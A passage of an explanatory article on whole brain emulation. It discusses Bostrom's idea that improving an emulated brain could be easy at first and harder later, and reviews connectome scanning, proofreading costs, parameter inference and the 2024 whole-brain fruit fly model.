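# Whole brain emulation: why improving an emulated brain may be easy at first and harder later

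## What whole brain emulation and recalcitrance mean

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed way of running a particular brain on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond to one another, and build a software model that behaves as the original brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford, and a small research field has since worked on parts of the problem. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The most complete models so far are of worms and fruit flies.

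Most writing on whole brain emulation asks whether a human emulation is possible and when it might arrive. The economist Robin Hanson, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also asked what would happen next and reached similar conclusions. The first human emulation would be very hard to make. Improving it would then be easy for a while, but the difficulty would rise again once people had made the easy improvements. Bostrom calls this difficulty recalcitrance. No human emulation exists, so the claim is a forecast, and how much it predicts depends on what one means by an emulation and by an improvement.

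### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another, so that a laptop can run games written for an old console. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. They also give a stricter version. Take a system whose state at time *t* is *x(t)*, and write

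$$x(t+1) = f(u(t), x(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(x(t))$$

where *u* is the input, *y* is the output, *f* is the rule that carries the state forward and *g* is the rule that reads an output off the state. Another system simulates this one if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if its own forward rule is also *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

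Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy of a brain that starts out slightly different from the original will drift away from it, however good the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard than an exact match: the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, and it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The trouble is that a diary holds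 far too little information to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it. (The example is a bit generous to emulations. People misremember their childhoods with great confidence, and a faithful emulation would do the same. But it would go wrong for the author's own reasons, and the diary model would not.)

How much of a brain an emulation must reproduce depends on the level of description. A console emulator, for example, reproduces what the old processor did to the bits in memory and ignores the electricity in its transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level below which finer detail stops mattering to behaviour, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Nobody knows where it lies. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants put it somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside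 each cell. Two thought that the first emulations might have to include the structure and placement of protein complexes, even if mature ones could later do without that detail. This minority view matters for recalcitrance because an emulation that starts out with too much detail has a lot of room for easy improvement.

Zanichelli and colleagues have tried to make the term harder to misuse. They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the real brain. They also set minimum properties for what they call a minimal brain emulation, and they grade models on criteria such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and whether connections change with experience. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and its faithfulness must still be measured by comparing its predictions with a real brain. When they rated existing models across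 ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

### From a scan to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole brain emulation into three capabilities. The first is scanning, which means preparing a brain, cutting it into manageable pieces and imaging them in enough detail to see whatever the model needs. The second is translation, in which software traces the cells through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates the numbers that govern how each part responds. The third is simulation, in which a computer runs the model forward in time, along with a simulated body and probably some surroundings for it to sense and act in.

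A template is the stored result of scanning one brain. Carl Shulman used the word in a 2008 exchange with Hanson, pointing out how easily a project could copy one. An operator can start any number of emulations from a single template, each of which then has its own experiences. Hanson calls each running copy an "em". A project pays to scan and translate a brain only once, but it pays to run each copy for as long as that copy runs. So once a good template exists, most of the cost is computing, and a cheaper way to run the model cuts the cost of every emulation.

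Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it thinks. The builders would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which one moment's state leads to the next. Thought should then emerge from the parts, whether or not the builders can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom do concede that some functional understanding is necessary, at least to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result. A large part of emulation's appeal is that it could produce a working mind without a theory of minds. But without that theory, the owners of the first emulation could have very little idea which part to change to make it work better.

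### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom writes the growth of a machine's intelligence as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of design effort needed per unit of improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, expresses the rate of improvement in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or *dI/dt = O/R*.

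Effort and recalcitrance can rise together, which hides the change in both. Suppose ten engineers take a year to double the speed of an emulation, and a hundred equally good engineers then take another year to double it again. An outside observer sees the speed double every year, but the second doubling took ten times as much work, so recalcitrance per doubling has risen tenfold. Rising recalcitrance therefore need not slow progress if effort rises as fast. How the two interact over time can be worked out by solving the equation under different assumptions.

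First, "intelligence" needs a definition. Bostrom distinguishes systems that think faster, systems made of many minds working together, and systems that think better. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014) compares this with baking, where you can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Grace also illustrates the differences with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only somewhat sooner than one. It isn't obvious what it would mean for a person to have ten times the quality.

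An emulation's recalcitrance depends on whether "more intelligent" means faster, more numerous or better in quality. To make an emulation faster, programmers and chip designers have to run the same model through the same steps in less time, which they can do without understanding the mind inside. Making emulations more numerous takes almost no design effort, because the operator only has to start another copy. Recalcitrance is therefore close to zero, though the hardware still costs money. To make a better mind, someone has to find a better brain to scan or change the brain model, and changing the model on purpose requires the kind of understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Once the first emulation runs, improvement could therefore be easy in speed and number but still hard in quality.

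Benthall objects to this vagueness, noting that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, though he still finds the model useful for spelling out intuitions. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* is more critical. It reports that a search through the index of *Superintelligence* for a definition of optimisation power found the term explained only through the rate of change and recalcitrance, which are just as vague. Grace's guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), describes the relation as "true by definition". Bostrom more or less agrees, and calls the expression qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

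The complaint seems right. If recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress, no observation could contradict the equation, and the substantive claims are the separate ones about how effort and difficulty will behave. This problem is easier to fix for emulations than for intelligence in general, at least when progress means reducing the hardware needed to run them. You can count effort in researcher-years and progress in emulated researchers per unit of hardware, as Shulman did in the 2008 reply to Hanson, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, but there is no comparable unit for quality.

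Even with good units, the choice of scale can change whether recalcitrance rises or falls, and by how much. In the example of the engineers, the second doubling took ten times the effort of the first but added twice as much speed, since it went from two to four times the original speed and the first went from one to two. Recalcitrance therefore rose tenfold per doubling but only fivefold per unit of speed added. If every doubling took the same effort, recalcitrance would be flat per doubling but would fall per unit added, so a claim that it rises or falls should state the scale.

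### A curve in three phases

Bostrom's claim about emulation takes up only a page or two of *Superintelligence*. In Grace's summary, recalcitrance on the way to the first human emulation is hard to judge, though emulating an insect would make the path much clearer. Recalcitrance probably falls once human-level emulations exist. Before then, progress depends on expensive scanning equipment and slow image interpretation. Afterwards, people can make progress by manipulating software, and they also get new opportunities to organise the emulations. These opportunities eventually yield less and less, and recalcitrance rises again. Restrictive regulation might also raise it.

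Drawn as a curve, that is high ground before the first human emulation, a steep drop once it runs, and a climb afterwards. (Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. For emulation, at least, this is a mistake.)

Before the first emulation runs, "improvement" means getting closer to having one. Afterward, it means making an existing emulation faster, cheaper or smarter. These are different tasks, so the size of the drop in recalcitrance depends partly on how one compares them. A commenter on Grace's guide also suspects a bias in the comparison. Researchers have broken the work before the first emulation into a long list of sub-problems, which makes it look like a lot of work. Nobody has listed the later problems in the same detail, so they may look smaller than they are.

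Hanson described the core of the idea in the essay *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), six years before Bostrom's book. He imagined rival projects racing to build the first emulation. Each would begin with as much fidelity as it could afford, since the first goal is a working emulation that people can talk to. The winner would then try to make it cheaper, testing "multitudes of ways to cut corners" and checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to come easily at first, but expected further gains to quickly become hard to find. A few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the progress would come from many small improvements.

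Hanson's claim is narrower than Bostrom's. The easy gains Hanson describes come from making emulations cheaper to run, which allows them to run faster or in greater numbers. Hanson was more pessimistic about expanding and reorganising minds. People would make the easy improvements first there too, and Hanson's experience in AI research suggested that the remaining problems would be very hard, though perhaps not too hard for an enormously wealthy society.

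The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at once. He argued that saying we could emulate a whole bird is a much weaker claim than saying we could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works. He added that a technique that could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would also be powerful enough to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the gains were relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed. Sandberg and Bostrom lend this some support in their roadmap, where they allow that early emulations may need more detailed simulation than later ones, because nobody will yet have the experience to tell which elements are necessary.

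The reply is sound but limited. A project can learn which details are useless by removing them and watching what happens, without any theory of thought. But the size of the easy phase then depends on how wasteful the first emulation is. If computing power is scarce and the first team can barely run the coarsest model that works, most of the waste is already gone. Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" is a guess about that waste, which nobody has measured.

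The comments under Grace's guide include a related doubt about machine intelligence in general. A project struggling to reach human level will surely use every source of improvement it can find, so why would any easy ones remain afterwards? Hanson's scenario provides a partial answer for emulation. A project judges a shortcut by whether the emulation stays sane, which it can't test until it has a sane emulation to start from. Shortcuts that don't change the model's behaviour, such as tidier code, don't need this test, so a sensible team would probably have found many of them already.

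The improvements that people have proposed fall under a handful of headings.

- If the software arrives after the world has built plenty of computers, its owners can put the spare machines (the hardware overhang) to work straight away.
- Programmers can make the same model run in less time or on less hardware.
- Modellers can replace each neuron with a simpler one that has much the same effect on its neighbours.
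- Experimenters can alter the emulated brain itself, for instance by adding neurons to one area or making them more excitable, and keep the changes that help.
- Operators can choose whom to scan, train one emulation and copy it many times, and organise the copies into teams.

Each of these has its own recalcitrance, and they need not rise or fall together. The three-phase curve is their sum, smoothed by hand.

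Recalcitrance can also fall again after rising, as in Bostrom's example of a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges are easy to find, but the middle is harder because many of the remaining pieces look alike. The end is easy again because there are few pieces left and few places to put them. Someone who measured the difficulty only from the edges to the middle would see rising recalcitrance and might conclude that the puzzle was nearly impossible to finish. Work on an emulated brain could follow the same pattern if years of failed alterations taught the experimenters how the parts fit together, making later alterations easier to choose. It could also keep getting harder, and the early part of the curve would look the same in both cases.

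## Scanning a brain and mapping its wiring

A template starts with a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. Every method that can make one detailed enough to show single synapses works on dead tissue. Researchers usually ask for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, because the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron) are about 50 nanometres wide. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord, and an error in tracing one can cut the neuron off, in the map, from everything it connects to beyond that point.

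The most complete map so far is of a fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps one male's whole central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord (an insect's version of a spinal cord), and records what each step required.

### Preserving and cutting the tissue

Technicians fix a fresh brain by filling it with chemicals that lock its proteins in place, so that it keeps its shape. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. If the chemicals don't penetrate well or the stain takes unevenly, images of the affected tissue will be poor, and the team may not find out until much later.

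To reduce this risk, Berg and colleagues dissected hundreds of five-day-old male flies. They threw out the visibly damaged samples, examined 44 of the rest in detail with X-rays and kept the best one. A project to emulate a particular person would have only one brain, so it couldn't discard a damaged sample and use another.

The fly's nervous system was still too big to image in one block, so the team used a heated knife to cut it into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Cutting can damage or lose tissue, and software then has to rejoin the fibres on either side of each cut. Zanichelli and colleagues report that slices about a millimetre thick have worked reliably, but smooth slices become increasingly difficult to cut as the brain gets larger, and a human brain is about 140 millimetres wide.

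Expansion microscopy also starts with slices, but then enlarges them. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the contents apart. Routine methods enlarge the tissue 4 to 16 times. One that enlarges it about 24 times reveals features as small as 15 nanometres under a standard light microscope, which normally can't separate things closer than about 250 nanometres. The typical error is uneven swelling, which distorts the shapes that software must later trace.

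### Imaging

An electron microscope scans a beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. In the version that Berg and colleagues used, a second beam then mills away a layer 8 nanometres thick, and the microscope images the fresh surface underneath. The images form a stack of voxels (3D pixels). Seven of these machines ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, covering 0.08 cubic millimetres. Each machine could record 3 million voxels per second, so seven could have finished in about three months of continuous recording. Milling, sample changes and downtime presumably took up the other ten months.

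Faster microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one of these microscopes averages 100 to 200 million voxels per second over long periods, and that twenty of them running at the higher speed could image a mouse brain in about four years. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times larger. At the same speed, imaging it in one year would take about 190,000 microscopes, each costing $0.5 million to $10 million to set up.

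Expansion is attractive mainly because light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes. A method called LICONN has imaged expanded mouse tissue sharply enough to trace every neuron in a small block. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so a single microscope would need about 370 years for a mouse brain. But that microscope was ordinary and fairly inexpensive, and Zanichelli and colleagues argue that faster optics could bring the method up to the speed of electron microscopes.

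X-rays penetrate several millimetres of tissue, so a team can make fewer cuts, and they generally leave the sample intact for other kinds of imaging. Researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses under specialised conditions. However, the method needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users, and high doses of X-rays damage the tissue. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to scan a whole human brain this way at 300 nanometres. It has already reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, at which one beamline could scan the brain in a little over two years. That resolution is too coarse to show individual synapses, and a scan at 10 nanometres would contain 27,000 times as many voxels.

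### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

Software first aligns the images, because a slight shift between neighbouring slices can make a thin fibre appear to continue into another cell. A neural network then predicts which voxels belong to the same neuron, and other networks detect synapses. The result is a 3D image in which each colour should mark one cell.

The software that traces neurons through the images always makes some split errors, where it breaks one neuron into several pieces, and some merge errors, where it joins pieces of different neurons. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, so a mistake in only one image out of 10,000 would leave about five breaks in it.

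Software that detects synapses also makes errors. For the fly, Berg and colleagues compared the software's results with small blocks that people had labelled by hand. About 18% of the connections the software reported were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. It did especially badly in one part of the visual system, where some synapses had a shape that was rare in its training data. The team retrained it on examples from that region and added the synapses it had missed. Similar errors could have gone unnoticed in a region with unusual synapses and no labelled blocks.

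Proofreaders then correct the tracing. For the fly, 29 people did this over three years, putting in about 44 person-years. They attached cell bodies to their main fibres, separated falsely merged cells, traced the large branches and finally joined smaller fragments to them. Slashdot's *Google Scientists Unveil the Biggest, Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain* reports that when the fly project began, its champion Gerry Rubin estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. Better imaging and automated tracing therefore cut the human work by a factor of more than 100.

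Even this finished map is missing a lot. The proofreaders dealt with every fragment that had more than 100 synaptic connections, but 84.6 million fragments, most of them tiny, remain unattached to any neuron. Only 40.1% of connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. The missing ends are mostly on the receiving side, where the branches are thinner. Two neurons that connect strongly often connect at many points, so the map should still contain most of the strong connections but understate their strength. The map is good enough for a lot of neuroscience, but it falls short of the complete wiring with verified synapses that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a minimal brain emulation.

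Completing the last few percent of a wiring map takes a lot of work. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learned from proofreaders' earlier decisions and then attached some 200,000 small fragments to the fly's neurons automatically, with an error rate of about 3% that the team accepted. This raised the share of completed connections by only 1.3 percentage points, and doing it by hand would have taken about four person-years. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple statistics of the whole network settle towards fixed values as corrections accumulate. A team can therefore estimate how much more work would change those statistics and decide when to stop. An emulation might need a stricter test, since a network's overall statistics could settle well before the details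 of one animal's memories were right.

Proofreading a mammal's neurons takes far longer than proofreading a fly's. The fly took about half an hour of human work per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. In the largest mouse dataset, correcting only the local part of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. Pyramidal neurons are common in the cortex and are among the hardest cells to trace. By September 2024, the dataset contained more than a million proofreading edits, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, but people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of its neurons.

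### Labelling molecules

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. A model needs some of that chemistry, because a synapse that excites its target can look much like one that inhibits it. Berg and colleagues partly solved this by training a neural network to predict each synapse's neurotransmitter from its appearance, using cell types whose transmitter was already known. The predictions were usable for the common transmitters. The team had very little data for checking the serotonin and octopamine predictions, so they marked those results as unclear.

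Expansion microscopy can show molecules directly. Technicians add fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, then image them in the same tissue as the wiring. LICONN, for example, can distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Recent protocols detect about 20 proteins, but only in small samples. Doing this across a whole brain would require much faster staining and better automated analysis.

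Labels can also help with tracing. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method in which each neuron makes a random combination of protein tags. With 18 tags, there are 262,144 possible combinations, which act as barcodes. If a damaged slice interrupts an axon, software can match the barcodes on either side instead of guessing from the axon's shape.

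The cells have to make these proteins while they are alive, which usually means delivering new genes to them with a virus. Of the methods Zanichelli and colleagues mention for delivering genes through the bloodstream, the best reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. In mice, researchers may be able to improve on that through breeding or better viruses. Making a human template this way would require delivering genes to nearly every neuron in a living volunteer's brain, which is much more to ask than a scan after death.

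### The maps that exist

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a small worm. The next complete maps took decades. A fruit fly larva with 3,000 neurons followed in 2023 and the brain of an adult female fly in 2024, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A map of an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. With more than 166,000 neurons, it is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. In June 2026, Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reported another map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, made by adding the nerve cord to an earlier brain map.

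| Nervous system | What researchers have mapped to single synapses | State of proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | All 302 neurons, in about ten datasets | Complete |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 neurons | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | Female brain (about 140,000 neurons); male brain and nerve cord (about 166,700) | Complete by the field's standards |
| Zebrafish larva | Several whole brains imaged | Under way |
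| Mouse | About 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with 16,000 cells | 104 cells in the original release |

The mouse sample is about 0.2% of the brain and the human sample about 0.00007%. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the Janelia team's next targets are larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish.

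Forecasts in this field have tended to slip. In 2020 Janelia, the research campus behind the male fly map, said it was on track to finish mapping the entire fly nervous system by 2022. The preprint came out in 2025, three years late. That delay isn't bad for a project of this kind, but the team had already mapped a large part of a fly brain when it made the forecast.

### What a mouse brain would cost

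Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent larval zebrafish work has cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The true cost with the same methods would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger than a fly's and harder to proofread.

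In 2023, the medical charity Wellcome studied in detail what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the manual work at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Asimov Press now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough.

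In December 2024, Payne had similarly predicted that the cost would fall a hundredfold within five years. Payne works for the non-profit E11 Bio, which develops the barcoding method the forecast depends on, so the forecast is a developer's hope for its own technology. Still, one can check where the savings would have to come from.

- **Imaging.** Payne expects expansion and fast light microscopes to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, which would bring Wellcome's figure down to $20–30 million.
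- **Automated tracing.** Wellcome allowed about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. Payne expects more efficient software to do this 10 to 100 times more cheaply, for $8–80 million.
- **Proofreading.** This was more than 95% of the cost. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system released in 2025, joins fragments in many possible ways and scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. It increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse cortex. If that gain held across the brain, $7–21 billion would shrink to $83–250 million.

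These add up to about $110–360 million. The forecast of $100 million is therefore optimistic but not absurd, and barcodes could reduce the proofreading further. However, nobody has shown these savings together. Google tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, while the cheap imaging and the barcodes come from expansion microscopy. Tracing software from electron microscopy worked well when reused for LICONN, which suggests that PATHFINDER could also be adapted. Nobody knows how well it would work on a whole brain, with its damaged slices and patchy staining.

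The images are also hard to store. Scanning a mouse brain at 10 nanometres produces about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of images. Wellcome's figure was half that, 500 petabytes, and storing one byte per voxel instead of two would explain the difference. A human brain produces 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Payne notes that keeping a mouse's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the hoped-for price of the whole project, and proposes to reduce the data to a compact form as it arrives.

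Discarding image data is risky for an emulation because nobody yet knows which details of a brain affect its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues advise early projects to keep enough raw data to see structures inside the cells. Compression may resolve most of the conflict between saving storage and keeping detail, since current methods shrink the images 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing of the wiring. But compression might still remove some feature of a synapse that turns out to matter, and by then the tissue may no longer exist to be scanned again.

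### Scanning and recalcitrance

Scanning accounts for a large part of the high difficulty at the start of Bostrom's curve. Much of the problem is physical, since a microscope records a certain number of voxels per second and better programmers can do little to speed it up. Trial and error is also slow, because a flaw in the fixation may only show up after months of imaging. By contrast, once an emulation is running, programmers could copy it, edit the copy and see what happens, perhaps on the same day.

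A project scans a brain only once per template, so making its emulations run twice as fast requires no further microscopy. The 17 years in Wellcome's estimate for a mouse are therefore almost no help in predicting whether that doubling would take a week or a decade. The later work could still be hard, even though it involves no microscopes.

Some later improvements would require more scanning. If the first template turned out to lack data on a necessary kind of molecule, the team would have to go back to the preserved tissue, if any remained, or scan another brain. Emulating a more capable person would also require a new scan.

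Repeat scans should be cheaper than the first. Payne suggests that once a project has developed its methods and bought its microscopes, further mouse connectomes might cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million. At $10 million per mouse, scaling by volume alone puts a human connectome at about $24 billion. Software could make tracing and proofreading much cheaper still, but as it does, imaging time will account for more of the remaining cost.

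## Turning the map into a running simulation

To run a connectome as a model, a programmer also needs to know how strongly each synapse affects its target, how long signals take to arrive, how much input makes each cell fire and how quickly the cell recovers. Finding these numbers, or parameters, is probably the hardest part of translation. The adult fly brain has roughly 50 million synaptic connections, so a model of it needs tens of millions of parameters even if each connection gets only one.

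### Where the numbers come from

The most direct method is to guide a glass electrode onto a living neuron, inject current and record the response. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts years more of this work for the fly alone, whose brain has thousands of cell types. Measuring one cell of each type and applying the results to the others of that type would save a lot of effort, if cells of the same type behave alike.

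Modellers can also infer parameters from structure and molecules. A large synapse is usually a strong one, and the proteins in a cell's membrane affect how it fires. But to turn these clues into numbers, researchers first have to record the activity of a set of neurons and then map the same neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare and consider inferring function directly from structure an unsolved problem. A solution would carry over to later brains, so translating a second template should take much less work than translating the first.

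Where recordings of neural activity exist, modellers can adjust a model's unknown parameters until its activity matches the recordings. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues instead fitted a model of the fly's visual system to a task. They took the wiring of 64 cell types and trained the remaining parameters until the network could process visual motion. Its predictions then matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. This approach requires knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier for a motion-detecting circuit than for most of the human cortex.

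### Two neurons and one recording

Fitting a model to recordings has a basic weakness, which two neurons are enough to show. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, and a signal *s* from somewhere else in the brain reaches both. Nobody is recording *s*. If the effects simply add up, then

$$a = s + u, \qquad b = wa + ks$$

where *a* and *b* are the activity of A and B in spikes per second above their resting rates, *w* is the strength of the synapse from A to B, *k* is the strength of the hidden signal's effect on B, and *u* is any extra activity that an experimenter causes in A.

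If the experimenter only watches, *u* is zero and *b = (w + k)a*. Suppose B's activity is always twice A's. The experimenter can then infer only that *w + k* = 2. A may drive B by itself (*w* = 2, *k* = 0). The synapse may do nothing while both cells follow the hidden signal (*w* = 0, *k* = 2). Or A may drive B more strongly while the hidden signal suppresses B (*w* = 3, *k* = −1). All three models fit the recording perfectly, and a longer recording wouldn't distinguish them.

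Now the experimenter stimulates A, adding 5 spikes per second. B's activity becomes *(w + k)s + wu*, so it rises by 5*w*: by 10 in the first model, 0 in the second and 15 in the third. One stimulation has identified the right model. The wiring map alone couldn't have done this, because it shows that the synapse exists but not how well it works. (If the map had shown no synapse, *w* would have been zero and there would have been nothing to test.)

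Larger circuits have the same problem. In 2004, Eve Marder's laboratory simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the nervous system that controls a crustacean's stomach, and found that very different sets of parameters produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

This matters because the models stop behaving identically when something changes. An emulation with the wrong *w* could seem normal until somebody altered neuron A to improve it, and then B would respond in a way that the original brain never would. Experimenting on an emulation therefore requires more accurate parameters than just talking to it.

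Experimenters can stimulate chosen cells with optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use connectomes to decide which cells to stimulate, and build an "effectome", a map of how strongly neurons influence one another. They think this could work across the whole nervous system of a small animal such as the worm.

It will be far harder in mammals. Even in small animals, the best simultaneous recordings cover only about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many cells. In mice the record is about a million cortical neurons. Human recordings come from tiny volumes of tissue in patients. A human emulation would therefore have to rely mostly on inference from structure and molecules, using rules researchers had worked out in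 smaller animals.

### How much detail to simulate

The number of parameters depends on how finely the model describes each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of detail from spiking networks down to molecules and estimate the computing power each would need to run one human brain in real time. Each level includes what the levels above it track.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
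|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations and voltages within each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10²⁷ |
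| Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Spiking models usually use point neurons, which leave out the cell's shape and have only a few variables. The most common kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Models at the electrophysiology level are usually compartment models, which divide the cell into electrically linked pieces and simulate each one.

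The levels that most of the Oxford workshop's participants favoured run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a ten-million-fold range in the hardware for one emulation. Hanson's easy savings in computation would have to come from roughly within this range. If the first emulation ran at the electrophysiology level and spiking neurons later turned out to be enough, it would need only a ten-thousandth as many operations per second. An emulation could also mix levels. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a console emulator can run ordinary arithmetic directly on the host machine but may need a detailed electronic model for an analogue video effect. A brain emulation might need more chemistry in some regions than in others.

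Zanichelli and colleagues more recently estimated that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million operations per second with a point model, or 4 million with five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, somewhat less than the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. Even the five-compartment model is crude, though, and the estimate doesn't show whether it would be good enough.

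### The whole-brain fly model

The best evidence for simple neuron models comes from the fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used predicted neurotransmitters to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They didn't measure each strength or train the network to behave like a fly.

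The model worked better than one might expect. Activating its sugar-sensing neurons produced activity in neurons that take part in feeding, and activating touch neurons on the antennae produced activity in the circuit for antennal grooming. The team also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, then confirmed predictions by activating neurons with light in living flies. Wiring, signs and synapse counts therefore reveal a good deal about how these pathways work.

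But both behaviours are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. Correctly predicting which neurons sugar activates is weak evidence that the same model could support navigation or memory.

The 2024 fly model also isn't an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard. Their criteria for a minimal brain emulation use seven scales from pure simulation to full emulation. The table gives the two ends of each scale and where the model falls.

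| Scale | Pure simulation | Full emulation | The 2024 fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Real connectome, with gaps and errors |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Roughly the whole brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change, grow and disappear | None |
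| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

The model scores well on wiring and coverage but is at the bottom of the scales for plasticity and neuromodulation. Plasticity means connections change with experience, which is how brains learn. Neuromodulation is how chemicals such as dopamine and hormones change the way whole circuits respond. Without these, the model can't learn that a smell predicts food, and it responds to sugar the same way whether the fly has just eaten or is starving.

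### Giving the fly a body

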